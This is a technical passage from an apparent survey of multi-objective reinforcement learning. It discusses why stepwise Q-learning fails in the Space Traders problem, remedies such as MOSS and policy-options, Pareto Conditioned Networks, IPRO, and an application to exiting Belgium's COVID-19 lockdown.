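An agent that leaves by Direct now arrives at B with a success tally of −0.1. Returning by Direct would bring the tally to 0.7, which is too low, while Indirect would bring it to 0.9, so the agent chooses Indirect and finds DI. It found DI in 10 of 20 runs with the constant learning rate and in all 20 with the decaying one.

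This works partly because of the particular threshold. The agent adds the full value of the return leg to its tally, although only 90 per cent of trips that leave by Direct reach that leg. The true average for DD is 0.62, but the agent calculates 0.7 at B. At a threshold of 0.76 the difference doesn't matter, because both figures are too low. If the user instead asked for 82 per cent success, which corresponds to 0.64, the agent would plan to return by Direct after leaving by either Direct or Teleport. At A it would find that both plans fall short of the threshold, and it would choose IT, although TI succeeds equally often and is faster by 3.5.

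Whether the redesign works also depends on when the penalty arrives. Ding and colleagues added a third state that delays the end of a failed mission when the trader leaves by Direct. The −1 then comes a step later, and a trader that reaches B by Direct again has a success tally of zero. With the decaying learning rate, all 20 runs ended on ID. With the constant rate, 14 did, and none found DI. In a larger problem, a designer would have to know how each failure unfolds to place the penalties correctly.

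### Counting the trips that failed

Ding and colleagues next gave the agent statistics about other episodes. Their algorithm, Multi-objective Stochastic State Q-learning (MOSS), records how often the agent visits each state, its average tally on arrival, and its average return in all episodes and in those that visit the state. From these it estimates the average return that each action would give over all episodes:

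U(a) = p(P + Q(a)) + (1 − p)E′

Here p is the probability of visiting the state, P is the average tally on arrival, Q(a) is the estimated future reward of action a, and E′ is the average return of episodes that never visit the state. The agent applies u to U(a).

Suppose that the trader always leaves by Direct. It reaches B with probability 0.9 and an average tally of (0,−6), and the trips that fail before B return (0,−1). The estimates at B are

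Indirect: 0.9 × (1,−16) + 0.1 × (0,−1) = (0.9,−14.5)

Direct: 0.9 × (0.9,−13.9) + 0.1 × (0,−1) = (0.81,−12.61)

These are exactly the mean returns of DI and DD. They show that returning by Direct would miss the threshold, so the agent now chooses Indirect. MOSS found DI in 15 runs with the constant learning rate and in all 20 with the decaying one.

Ding and colleagues then swapped the time costs of the two legs. In this version ID returns (0.9,−15.5) and DI returns (0.9,−18.7), so ID is the best policy, but MOSS never found it. Its final policies were the same as before. With the constant rate, 15 runs ended with DI, three with IT and two with TI. With the decaying rate, 20 runs ended with DI.

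This happens because the agent explores while it learns. It sometimes leaves A by Direct or Teleport, and some of those trips fail. Its statistics include these failures, so p is below 1 even if its preferred policy always reaches B. The estimated success rate for returning by Direct is 0.9p, which drops below 0.88 once more than about 2.2 per cent of trips fail on the first leg. The agent then returns by Indirect regardless of how long each route takes. The unmodified agent always returns by Direct. MOSS always returns by Indirect, which happens to be right in the original problem, so its 20 correct runs there are weak evidence that it solves the general problem.

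In *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, Ding (2022) tried to remove the effect of exploration with a version of MOSS that alternates between learning, when the agent explores, and gathering statistics, when it follows only its preferred policy. With a constant learning rate, it found the best policy in 13 of 20 runs on the original problem and in 6 of 20 with the costs exchanged. With a decaying rate, it still found the best policy in 13 runs on the original problem. According to Ding, the agent is easily trapped because the statistics describe its current policy, which may not be the best one.

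The agent can get stuck on either ID or DI because switching between them requires changing both legs at once, and it considers only one leg at a time. If the agent currently leaves by Indirect, every trip reaches B and returning by Direct is acceptable. If it returns by Direct, it can meet the threshold only by leaving by Indirect. ID is therefore stable. DI is also stable, because an agent that leaves by Direct has to return by Indirect, and for an agent that returns by Indirect, Direct is the fastest acceptable way to leave.

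### Choosing a whole policy at the start

In Ding and colleagues' last method, the agent chooses both legs together. The method uses options, which are courses of action that an agent commits to in advance and follows for several steps. Each of the nine policies is an option, which the paper calls a policy-option. The agent picks one before leaving A and follows it until the episode ends. It learns an average return for each policy and applies u to those averages, as SER requires.

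The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, that ended on the best policy.

| Method | Version of the problem | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Q-learning | original | 1 | 0 |
| Redesigned rewards | original states | 10 | 20 |
| Redesigned rewards | extra state | 0 | 0 |
| MOSS | original | 15 | 20 |
| MOSS | time costs exchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Policy-options | original | 14 | 20 |
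| Policy-options | time costs exchanged | 13 | 19 |
| Policy-options | extra state | 10 | 20 |

With a decaying learning rate, committing to a whole policy succeeded in 59 of 60 runs and was the only method that worked on every version the researchers tested it on. This supports their diagnosis that choosing separately at each state causes the failure. The policy-options agent does not track accrued reward. It does well because it does not choose again at B, where the available averages leave out the failed trips.

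### Noisy estimates

Policy-options fell to between 10 and 14 correct runs when the learning rate stayed constant. Since this agent compares whole policies, only errors in its estimates can explain the wrong choices.

With a constant learning rate of 0.01, each new outcome moves the estimate about 1 per cent of the way towards that outcome, so the estimate never settles. DI succeeds 90 per cent of the time, only 0.02 above the threshold of 0.88. A running average of its successes has a standard deviation of about 0.021, so it would be below the threshold roughly a sixth of the time. TI succeeds 85 per cent of the time, and its estimate would be above the threshold roughly an eighth of the time. When TI's estimate is above the threshold, the agent prefers TI to DI because TI is faster. The final policy of a run therefore depends partly on chance outcomes in its last few hundred trips.

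Ding and colleagues observed this in one run. DD, whose true success rate is 81 per cent, had several lucky successes in a row shortly before episode 10,000 and again around episode 18,000, and each time it briefly became the agent's preferred policy. A decaying learning rate helps because late outcomes then barely change the estimates.

Noisy estimates matter less for an agent with a single objective. If a small error leads it to choose the wrong action, the two actions must have been nearly equal in value, so it loses little. With a threshold, a small error can cause a large loss. Ding and colleagues compare an action worth (10,5) with one worth (8.5,6), where the user wants as much of the second objective as possible and subtracts 100 if the first is below a threshold. With a threshold of 8.8, the true utilities are 5 and −94. (The paper prints the threshold as 0.88, which both actions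 would meet.) If the agent overestimates the first objective of the second action by 0.5, it values that action at 6 and picks it, losing 99.

The same noise affected every method in the table. It produced the unmodified agent's one success, since that agent always chose ID when its estimates were accurate.

### Too many policies to list

Policy-options cannot be a general solution, because the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Space Traders has two states and three actions, so it has only 3² = 9 policies. A grid of 100 squares with four moves from each has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The agent would have to try each policy many times to estimate its average return. Treating each policy as one arm of a slot machine would let the agent use efficient learning methods, but it would not reduce the number of policies.

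Ding and colleagues suggest that an agent might commit to a plan for only part of an episode and change it only in states where the next transition involves no chance. That could reduce the number of plans in problems with few random events. It would not help in Space Traders, because both planets have actions with uncertain outcomes.

Vincent's K-learning, published in 2024, makes the agent's estimates depend on the whole path it has taken instead of only the current state. Ding and colleagues report that it usually finds the best SER policy on problems of this kind, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states, which is much the same difficulty as with listing the policies.

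They consider policy-gradient methods more promising. These methods adjust the parameters of a whole policy in small steps that improve its overall result, so they can change both legs of the journey at once. A policy that makes random choices can also change gradually from ID to DI. If the trader leaves by Direct on 10 per cent of trips and returns by Indirect on about 9 per cent, it still succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but its average time falls from 19.9 to about 19.4. Further small changes of the same kind lead to DI.

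One objection to policy gradients is that they usually produce stochastic policies, which some applications can't accept. Ding and colleagues cite Röpke and others (2024), who found that their policy-gradient algorithms typically moved towards deterministic policies during training. Ding and colleagues did not test such a method on Space Traders.

They also suggest learning the full distribution of returns instead of the average. This might reduce the harm from noisy estimates, but the agent still would not know how many trips failed before reaching B, because the distribution would cover only what can happen after B.

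The failure requires all four of these conditions: a stochastic environment, a non-linear utility function, the SER criterion, and an agent that chooses each action from estimated values. Much earlier research lacked at least one of them. Many methods assume linear utility, others optimise ESR, and Pareto Conditioned Networks are meant for deterministic environments. The standard test problems also made the failure hard to notice. Of the four in the first widely used collection, three are deterministic and the fourth has randomness in only one state. The newer MO-Gymnasium collection includes more randomness, but often only in the starting state.

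### Value function interference

An agent can also reject the best policy because it averages returns that should stay separate. Vamplew and colleagues call this value function interference. It caused the error in the earlier example, where (7,−1,−5) and (7,−5,−1) are each worth 9 but their average, (7,−3,−3), is worth only 5, so the agent prefers a branch worth 7.

In the deterministic version, where the average comes from random tie-breaking, the harm depends on the criterion. Under ESR, an agent that tosses a coin between the two actions gets a utility of 9 in every episode, so the estimate of 5 is wrong. Under SER, the estimate is right because the coin-tossing policy's average return is (7,−3,−3), so randomly mixing two good policies produces a bad one. Under either criterion, the agent could get a utility of 9 by always taking the same action.

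The estimate doesn't have to be near the midpoint to cause trouble. If a fraction x of it comes from (7,−1,−5) and the rest from (7,−5,−1), its utility is

9 − 16x + 16x²

This exceeds 7 only when x is below about 0.15 or above about 0.85. The agent therefore enters the better branch only if one of the two tied actions accounts for more than about 85 per cent of the estimate.

The formula also explains why, when ties were broken at random, failures were most common at moderate learning rates. A low rate moves the estimate only slightly after each episode, so the estimate tends to stay near one of the two returns. A very high rate moves it most of the way from one return to the other. A moderate rate leaves it between them, where its utility is lowest. More exploration made failures more frequent and spread them over a wider range of learning rates.

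Always breaking ties in favour of the lower-numbered action could have improved the results only because the better branch happens to have the lower number at the start. Vamplew and colleagues checked this with an agent that always favoured the higher number. It ended on the worse policy in 1,385 fewer trials than the agent that broke ties at random, compared with 1,493 fewer for the lower-number rule. More than 90 per cent of the improvement therefore came from removing the randomness.

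They also removed the tie by lowering the first entry of one of the two rewards by 0.0001. Almost all trials then ended on the best policy at every setting, even with random tie-breaking. The small difference helped because the agent soon stopped switching between the two options.

Noisy estimates can cause the same switching without an exact tie. Each time an error changes the agent's preferred action in a later state, the estimates for earlier states start to drift from one return vector towards another. Vamplew and colleagues expect this to be worse in systems that use neural networks, where other researchers have found that the preferred actions change very often during training.

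There are two suggested remedies for the ESR case. The agent can learn the probability of each return vector, apply u to each vector and then average the results by probability, which gives 9 in the example. Alternatively, it can learn from a scalar reward on the augmented state, but then it no longer has separate estimates for each objective. Those estimates would help people understand its choices and let it learn policies for several utility functions at once.

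## Pareto Conditioned Networks: one network that aims for a chosen return

In Space Traders, the most reliable method was to choose a whole policy before the first step, but an agent can't list every policy in a larger problem. A target return can also commit an agent to one policy, and there are often far fewer returns worth aiming for than policies. Deep Sea Treasure, for example, has an enormous number of policies but only ten returns on its Pareto front. The agent has to know which returns it can reach and which action keeps the chosen return achievable.

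### Following a stored return

Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, did this with a table. For each state and action, their method, Pareto Q-learning, stores the average immediate reward and the set of undominated returns the agent can still collect from the next state.

In their example, the first action gives a reward of (0.2,0) and leads to a state with three options, which give (0.9,0.5), (2.0,0.4) and (0,0.6). The possible total returns are therefore (1.1,0.5), (2.2,0.4) and (0.2,0.6). If the user picks (2.2,0.4) as the target, (2.0,0.4) remains after the first action, so the agent takes the option that gives exactly that. None of the three options dominates another, so without the target the agent would have no basis for choosing.

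In general, let R be the stored reward for an action and Q one of the returns stored for the next state. The agent looks for an action and a Q that satisfy

R + γQ = target

It takes that action, and Q becomes the new target.

This works reliably only if each action always leads to the same next state. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the agent can collect (8,0) or to one where it can collect (0,8). The table lists the average, (4,4), but (4,4) isn't available in either state, so the agent can't find a Q to continue with. For such cases, Van Moffaert and Nowé relax the rule so that the agent takes the action whose R + γQ is closest to the target, measured by the sum of the differences on all objectives. They tested this on a grid where 5 per cent of moves went in a random direction. The average return over many runs approached the target, although single runs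 could miss it.

### Returns as commands

A table doesn't work when the state is a camera image or a position on a continuous map, so Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), the method of Reymond and colleagues, uses a neural network instead. Its design comes from two papers that appeared in the same month, both on agents with a single objective.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to obey commands of the form "collect this much reward in this many steps". The method is "upside-down" because the network takes the return as an input and outputs an action, whereas Q-learning predicts the return. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, observed that a poor episode, though a bad example of how to earn a high return, is a perfect example of how to earn the return it got. Every recorded episode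 can therefore be used for supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that come with the right answer.

Srivastava and colleagues give a formula for what the network should learn. For a state s, a horizon h (the number of steps left) and a desired return R, the probability of action a should be

N(s, h, R, a) / N(s, h, R)

The denominator counts the recorded stretches of experience that began in s, lasted h steps and earned R. The numerator counts those that also began with action a. Suppose the agent has tried each of the nine sequences in the two-round game once. Two of them, X then Z and Z then X, earned (7,3), so the formula gives X and Z a probability of one half each for that target. Only Z then Z earned (6,6), so Z gets a probability of 1 for that target.

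In most problems, the exact combination of state, horizon and return never occurs in the data, so a neural network fills the gaps by producing similar outputs for similar inputs.

PCN takes the same three inputs, except that the return is now a vector. One branch of the network processes the state, and another processes the horizon and target return. Each branch outputs 64 numbers between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and a final set of layers turns the result into one score per action. Kumar and colleagues had found that multiplying the target into the network worked much better than appending it to the inputs, because multiplication ensures that the target affects the output.

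### Turning an episode into training examples

After each episode, PCN labels every step with the number of steps that were left and the return that followed. In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, rewards are written here as (treasure, time), and each move uses one unit of time. On one short trip, the submarine moves right, then down twice, and finds a treasure worth 2.

| State | Reward received | Steps left | Return that followed | Action to learn |
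|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0,−1) | 3 | (2,−3) | right |
| One square right | (0,−1) | 2 | (2,−2) | down |
| One right, one down | (2,−1) | 1 | (2,−1) | down |

The first row teaches the network that a submarine at the start that wants (2,−3) in three steps should move right.

The network can also learn from an inefficient trip. Suppose the submarine moves right, goes back left, and then moves down to the nearest treasure, worth 1. The whole trip returns (1,−3), which (2,−3) dominates. But its last step gives the network an example of moving down from the start square with one step left and a target of (1,−1), which is the best way to fetch that treasure.

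To train the network, PCN draws examples from its store and compares the network's probabilities with the recorded actions. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is

−log π(a | s, h, R)

where π is the probability that the network gave to the recorded action a. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 0.11 if it was 0.9. Adjusting the network to reduce the average loss pushes its probabilities towards the shares in the counting formula.

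In a deterministic problem, these examples stay valid. If moving right once led to (2,−3), it always can. Q-learning's training targets change, because its estimate for one action depends on what the agent currently prefers to do later. PCN also avoids value function interference, because it keeps different returns as separate targets instead of averaging them.

This argument assumes a deterministic environment. In a stochastic one, a high return may result more from luck than from the action. Training can also fail to converge, as the title of *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) indicates.

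### Acting on a target

After training, PCN has a list of the undominated returns in its store, each with the number of steps it took, and the user picks one. In a deterministic environment, a fixed deterministic policy gives the same return every episode, so SER and ESR rank the choices identically.

At each step the agent takes the action with the highest score. It then subtracts the reward it received from the target and reduces the horizon by one, to a minimum of one. A submarine that aims for (2,−3) and moves right has (2,−2) left to collect in two steps, which matches the second row of the table.

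Subtracting a negative reward raises the target, which can put it out of reach when the agent strays. If the submarine wanders for three steps without finding the treasure, its remaining target is (2,0). It can't collect any treasure without spending time, so no example in the store resembles this target. Srivastava and colleagues noticed the same effect in a simulated moon landing, and during evaluation they capped the target at an estimate of the highest possible return.

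Plain subtraction is exact only when γ is 1. With discounting it needs a correction, and the form of the correction depends on the training labels. Kumar and colleagues discount each label back to its own step, so the label at one step equals the reward plus γ times the label at the next. The target then has to follow the rule

target ← (target − r) / γ

which is the Pareto Q-learning rule rearranged. The formula in the PCN paper instead discounts every reward back to the start of the episode. In that case the rule at step t is

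target ← target − γᵗr

Reymond and colleagues write out the subtraction only for the first step, where γ⁰ is 1 and no correction is needed, and then tell the reader to repeat it. Their labels would also cause a problem under discounting, because the same continuation gets a smaller label later in the episode, and the network is given the number of steps left but not the number that have passed.

The error can be large. Suppose an agent earns 1 at each of 50 steps and γ is 0.99, so its discounted return is 39.5. After 40 steps, plain subtraction leaves a target of −0.5. The correct target is 9.6, the value of the ten remaining rewards discounted to that moment.

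This problem probably did not affect the original experiments. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the PCN paper gives no discount factor for its results on the Minecart test problem, and infer from the numbers that it was most likely 1.

PCN subtracts each reward from its desired return, so it still needs rewards after deployment, or an accurate reward model in their place. Pareto Q-learning needs neither because it subtracts the average reward stored in its table.

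### Searching for better returns

PCN can only learn to reach returns similar to those in its store, and the store begins with random behaviour. It improves the store by asking for slightly more than it has already achieved:

1. Pick one of the undominated returns in the store at random, together with its horizon.
2. Pick one objective to improve.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of that objective across the undominated returns in the store.
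4. Raise the objective by a random amount between zero and that standard deviation, and leave the others alone.
5. Run an episode with the new target, choosing each action at random according to the network's probabilities.
6. Label the episode with the return that it really earned, and add it to the store.

Suppose the undominated returns so far are (1,−1), (2,−3) and (3,−5). The treasure values have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so starting from (3,−5), PCN might set a target of up to 3.8 units of treasure in five steps.

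No policy can do this, because (3,−5) is already on the Pareto front and the raised target would dominate it. The same is true whenever PCN starts from a return on the true front. Such a request can still lead to a discovery, because the network's prediction and the random choice of actions may carry the submarine past the third treasure to the fourth, which is worth 5 and takes seven steps. Step 6 then records the trip with the return it actually earned. A modest increase keeps the request close to those in the training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that, for single-objective agents, training does not constrain what a policy will do when the target is far above anything in its data.

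The store has a fixed size, so PCN must also discard some episodes. In the single-objective method, Srivastava and colleagues keep those with the highest returns. With several objectives there is no single ranking, and if the agent keeps only the undominated episodes and there are few of them, it repeats similar trips and learns less and less from each.

PCN therefore calculates two distances for each episode. The first, d, is the distance from the episode's return to the nearest undominated return, which is zero if the episode is itself undominated. The second, the crowding distance, measures how isolated the return is. PCN calculates it by sorting the returns on each objective, taking the gap between the neighbours on either side, and adding the gaps across objectives. Among the five undominated returns of the two-round game, (7,3) lies between 6 and 8 on the first objective and between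 0 and 6 on the second, so its crowding distance is 2 + 6 = 8.

An episode normally scores −d. If its crowding distance is 0.2 or less, it scores 2(−d − c) instead, where c is a small constant. Without c, duplicates of an undominated episode would go unpenalised, because their d is zero and doubling it changes nothing. PCN discards the episodes with the lowest scores, which keeps the stored episodes spread out along the front. Lorenz Conditioned Networks, a later variant for transport planning, changes the criterion for keeping returns.

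### The original experiments

Reymond and colleagues compared PCN with two methods that also try to find the whole Pareto front without assuming a linear utility. The Radial Algorithm trains a fixed number of separate policies, each with a different weighting of the objectives in its updates, and shares no experience between them. Multi-Objective Natural Evolution Strategies (MONES) learns a probability distribution over the parameters of a policy. Each draw gives a different policy, but the user can't tell what a policy will return without running it.

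The main tests used Deep Sea Treasure and two other problems:

- **Minecart**, where a cart drives across a continuous map to mine two kinds of ore and bring them home. The three objectives are the amounts of each ore and the fuel used.
- **Crossroad**, a traffic simulation that the researchers built themselves. The agent sees an image-like picture of a junction and decides at each moment whether to switch the lights. It should let as many cars through as possible and keep waiting times short.

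The evaluation used hypervolume and the epsilon-indicator. The epsilon-indicator is the largest gap on any objective between a return on the true front and the nearest return that the method discovered, so lower is better. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Problem | Measure | PCN | MONES | Radial Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | hypervolume | 22,845 ± 19 | 17,385 ± 6,521 | 22,437 ± 49 |
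| Deep Sea Treasure | epsilon | 0.039 ± 0.087 | 0.687 ± 0.222 | 0.667 ± 0.000 |
| Minecart | hypervolume | 197.6 ± 0.7 | 123.8 ± 23.0 | 123.9 ± 0.3 |
| Minecart | epsilon | 0.271 ± 0.087 | 1.596 ± 0.889 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Crossroad | hypervolume | 539.5 ± 6.3 | 429.1 ± 27.5 | 466.0 ± 31.2 |
| Crossroad | epsilon | 0.247 ± 0.172 | 0.660 ± 0.200 | 0.408 ± 0.039 |

On Deep Sea Treasure, hypervolume barely distinguishes PCN from the Radial Algorithm. The Radial Algorithm found only the nearest and farthest treasures, like the linear agents that Shah and Jeewa tested, yet its hypervolume was 98 per cent of PCN's. The epsilon-indicator does reflect the treasures it missed. The treasure worth 24 takes 13 steps, while the nearest return that the Radial Algorithm found takes one. Dividing this 12-step gap by the front's span of 18 steps gives 0.667.

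PCN's reported results on this problem are consistent with four runs that found the full Pareto front and one that missed only the treasure worth 74. If the reference point is zero treasure and 200 steps, the full front has a hypervolume of 22,855, and the front without that treasure has 22,807. Four runs with the first value and one with the second give exactly the mean and standard deviation that the paper reports. The epsilon figures also fit this explanation.

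In Minecart, the cart can carry 1.5 units of ore. Most of the policies PCN found filled it, with many different mixtures of the two ores, and a few saved fuel by returning with less ore. The other two methods found only a few mixtures and used more fuel for each. In Crossroad, PCN's returns dominated theirs almost everywhere. The exception was the policy of never switching the lights, which favours the main road. All three methods found it, since it only requires repeating one action.

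To test PCN with more objectives, Reymond and colleagues built Walkroom, a grid with two to nine dimensions, each corresponding to one objective. Each move subtracts one from the return on the objective for the dimension the agent moves along. The agent must reach an uneven border, where every exit gives a different undominated return. They generated the grids at random and ran each method 20 times for each number of dimensions.

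With up to four objectives, MONES matched or beat PCN on the epsilon-indicator. PCN was generally better on hypervolume and on the average gap, so it probably covered most of the front well but missed a few returns. The standard epsilon-indicator measures only the worst gap, so one missing return is enough to produce a poor score. Beyond four objectives, MONES did much worse than PCN. The Radial Algorithm did badly throughout, and the researchers couldn't run it with more than five objectives because the number of separate policies it needs grows exponentially.

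### Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation

Users of PCN can't tell how much of the Pareto front it has missed. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) address this with Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which searches for one policy at a time and records where undiscovered returns could still lie.

Each search starts from a referent, a return vector that the new policy has to beat on every objective. The learner scores a policy with expected return v by its smallest improvement over the referent r:

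minⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ − rⱼ)

The constants λ put the objectives on a common scale. The researchers also add a small multiple of the sum of all the improvements, which helps break ties in favour of undominated returns.

In the two-round game, IPRO would begin by maximising each objective alone, which gives (8,0) and (0,8). Any other undominated return must beat (0,0) on both objectives, so (0,0) is the next referent. The return with the largest minimum improvement over (0,0) is (6,6), which improves both objectives by 6. Finding it rules out every return that (6,6) dominates, and also every return that would beat it on both objectives, because the search would have found that return instead. Two regions remain, with referents at (6,0) and (0,6). Searching from them finds (7,3) and (3,7).

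After these three searches, any return still missing can exceed the nearest known one by at most 1 on any objective. A user who accepts a tolerance of 1 can stop there. With a smaller tolerance, IPRO has to search the four remaining corners one by one, closing each when it finds nothing.

If every search gives a correct answer, IPRO is certain to get within the tolerance after a finite number of searches. Let k be the range of each objective divided by the tolerance, rounded up, and let d be the number of objectives. When all the ranges are equal, the limit is

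kᵈ − (k − 1)ᵈ

With k = 10, this is 19 searches for two objectives and 3,439 for four.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because the searches are hard. Finding a deterministic policy that beats a given referent is NP-hard when the policy may use memory, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Röpke and colleagues search with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which can miss a policy that exists. If a later search finds a return that an earlier one missed, IPRO corrects its record.

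Their agents combine the two remedies for stepwise choice. The agent observes the accrued reward, and the network takes the referent as an input, so one network can serve every search. Unlike PCN's target, the referent is a floor that the agent tries to exceed by as much as possible. With a referent of (0,0), an agent that could reach (6,6) would choose it over (1,1), even though both exceed the referent.

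### PCN in later comparisons

Röpke and colleagues tested IPRO with three standard learning algorithms. PPO and A2C are policy-gradient methods, and DQN is a form of Q-learning with a neural network. They compared IPRO with PCN and with two methods for linear utilities, GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning. The table shows the largest gap to any undominated return, averaged over five runs. Since the true front was not available for every problem, they used the best returns that any method had found in any run as the reference.

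| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

PCN matched IPRO on Deep Sea Treasure with fewer attempts, because it learns all its policies together while IPRO learns them one by one. The linear methods did poorly there because the front is concave, but they did best on Minecart, whose front was designed to be convex. This version of Minecart is stochastic, which PCN was not built for, but PCN still matched IPRO using PPO.

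The weak results for IPRO with DQN resemble the Space Traders case. IPRO scores the average return over all episodes, as SER requires, but the DQN agent adds the accrued reward from the current episode to its estimates. Röpke and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and say that the average accrued reward is usually impractical to compute. The mismatch can't explain the result on Reacher, though, because that problem is deterministic.

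Two other papers compared PCN with policy-gradient methods. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) came close to PCN's original hypervolume on Minecart, with less than half the standard deviation between runs. Its network receives a random code instead of a target return, and the code stays the same for the whole episode. This keeps the agent on one policy without subtracting rewards from a target, so it doesn't need rewards after deployment. But the code has no meaning to the user, who can't ask for a particular return and has to run the policies to see what returns they produce.

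Terekhov and Gulcehre trained a network that takes weights on the objectives as input. On a deterministic version of Minecart, their best design reached a hypervolume of 136.2, against 106.7 for PCN and 77.4 for Envelope Q-learning. These numbers are not comparable with PCN's original score of 197.6, because Terekhov and Gulcehre used a discount factor of 0.99. The ranking reversed when they measured average utility for users with randomly chosen linear weights. Envelope Q-learning scored highest with 0.38, followed by PCN with 0.30 and their own design with 0.27.

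PCN's most damaging result is on Reacher, where a robot arm with two joints has to keep its tip close to four points at once, and each point is an objective. The problem is deterministic and its front is mostly convex, so it should suit every method in these two comparisons, but PCN came last in both. Terekhov and Gulcehre suggest that their own designs did better partly because they choose actions at random, which lets a policy reach returns between those of deterministic policies. But Envelope Q-learning chooses actions deterministically, like PCN, and its hypervolume was over 40 per cent higher.

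Discounting may be part of the explanation. The appendix to *Divide and Conquer* (2024), an earlier version of the IPRO paper, lists 50 steps and a discount factor of 0.99 for Reacher, the same values that left a target of −0.5 in the example above. With these values, an implementation that subtracts plain rewards would give the network badly wrong targets towards the end of each episode. Neither comparison tests this separately, so the cause could also be exploration or the difficulty of covering a front with four objectives. Running PCN on Reacher with γ set to 1, or with the corrected subtraction, would help settle the question.

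## Conditioned networks for epidemic measures and transport lines

The original PCN experiments used games and small simulations. Two later projects applied target returns to models of real places, one to plan how Belgium could have left its first COVID-19 lockdown and the other to design transport lines through Xi'an and Amsterdam. Randomness in the epidemic model can keep the agent from reaching its target. The transport problem is deterministic but has up to ten objectives, which create too many possible targets for the agent to learn.

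### Leaving the Belgian lockdown

Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning*, used an epidemic model that several of them had helped to develop and fit to Belgian hospital admissions and antibody surveys. The model divides the population into ten age groups and tracks how many people in each are susceptible, exposed, infectious, in hospital, in intensive care, recovered or dead. The infection rate depends on how often people in each pair of age groups meet.

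The simulation starts on 1 March 2020 and imposes the real lockdown from 14 March. The agent takes over on 4 May, when the lockdown ended, and makes one decision a week until the end of August, about 17 in all. Each decision sets three numbers between 0 and 1, which are the shares of normal contacts that people may have at work (w), at school (s) and in leisure time (l). If each C is a table of normal contact rates in one setting, the rates in force are

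C(home) + w × [C(work) + C(transport)] + s × C(school) + l × [C(leisure) + C(other)]

The lockdown corresponds to shares of 0.2, 0 and 0.1. Schools stay closed in July and August whatever the agent chooses.

The agent tries to minimize both new hospital admissions and the number of contacts that people lose, which is a rough measure of the burden on society. In a second set-up, new infections replace hospital admissions.

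In the deterministic version of the model, a fixed proportion of each group moves from one stage to the next. In the random version, the number who move is drawn from a binomial distribution, as if a weighted coin were tossed for each person.

### From a list of actions to three amounts

PCN normally scores each action in a short list, which is impossible when the actions are continuous amounts. Reymond and colleagues therefore made the network output the three shares directly and trained it to reduce the squared difference between its output and the recorded shares. They added noise to the shares during training to make the agent explore. They also added noise to the target returns to keep the network from overfitting to the exact result of one random run.

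Training with squared error can make the network average different recorded actions. Suppose two stored episodes pass through the same state with the same remaining return, but one allows 20 per cent of leisure contacts and the other 80 per cent. The output with the smallest squared error is 50 per cent, which neither episode tried and which may lead to a different return. The original PCN would give each recorded action a probability of one half and then take one of them.

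### The policies it found

The researchers compared PCN with 100 fixed policies that each keep one level of restriction throughout. The table gives scores on hospital admissions and lost contacts for every set of policies, including those that PCN learned from infections. The gaps are distances to the best front known from all runs, with each objective rescaled. The figures are means over five runs.

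| Policies | Hypervolume | Largest gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN, admissions, deterministic | 0.679 | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| PCN, admissions, random | 0.674 | 0.085 | 0.017 |
| PCN, infections, deterministic | 0.668 | 0.084 | 0.021 |
| PCN, infections, random | 0.659 | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| Fixed policies | 0.600 | 0.106 | 0.058 |

PCN's returns dominated almost all of the fixed policies' returns. For the same number of lost contacts, some of its policies avoided more than 20,000 hospital admissions through the timing of their restrictions. The compromise policies kept the peak in admissions flat and relaxed the restrictions gradually over the summer. Even the strictest policy began to allow more work and leisure contacts at the end of July, when the epidemic had nearly died out.

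Some policies exploited the end date instead. They lifted restrictions too early, and infections were climbing again when the simulation stopped. Hospital admissions lag behind infections, so few of the new cases had reached a hospital by then and the returns looked good. PCN also found policies with similar returns that did not do this. A user can't choose between the two kinds by setting a target return, and so has to look at how each policy behaves or add an objective that penalises a growing epidemic at the end.

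### How close the agent came to its targets

Reymond and colleagues tested whether the agent does what the user asks by giving it each stored return as a target, running the policy several times and comparing the average result with the target.

| Objective besides lost contacts | Version | Largest gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | deterministic | 0.046 | 0.007 |
| Admissions | random | 0.068 | 0.024 |
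| Infections | deterministic | 0.056 | 0.008 |
| Infections | random | 0.058 | 0.011 |

An average gap of 0.007 is equivalent to 1,059 extra hospital admissions, and one of 0.024 to 3,633. (The paper's text swaps the two admission figures, but only this order makes them proportional to the gaps.) On the same scale, the largest gap in the random version would be about 10,300 extra admissions, roughly half the number that the better policies prevented compared with fixed restrictions.

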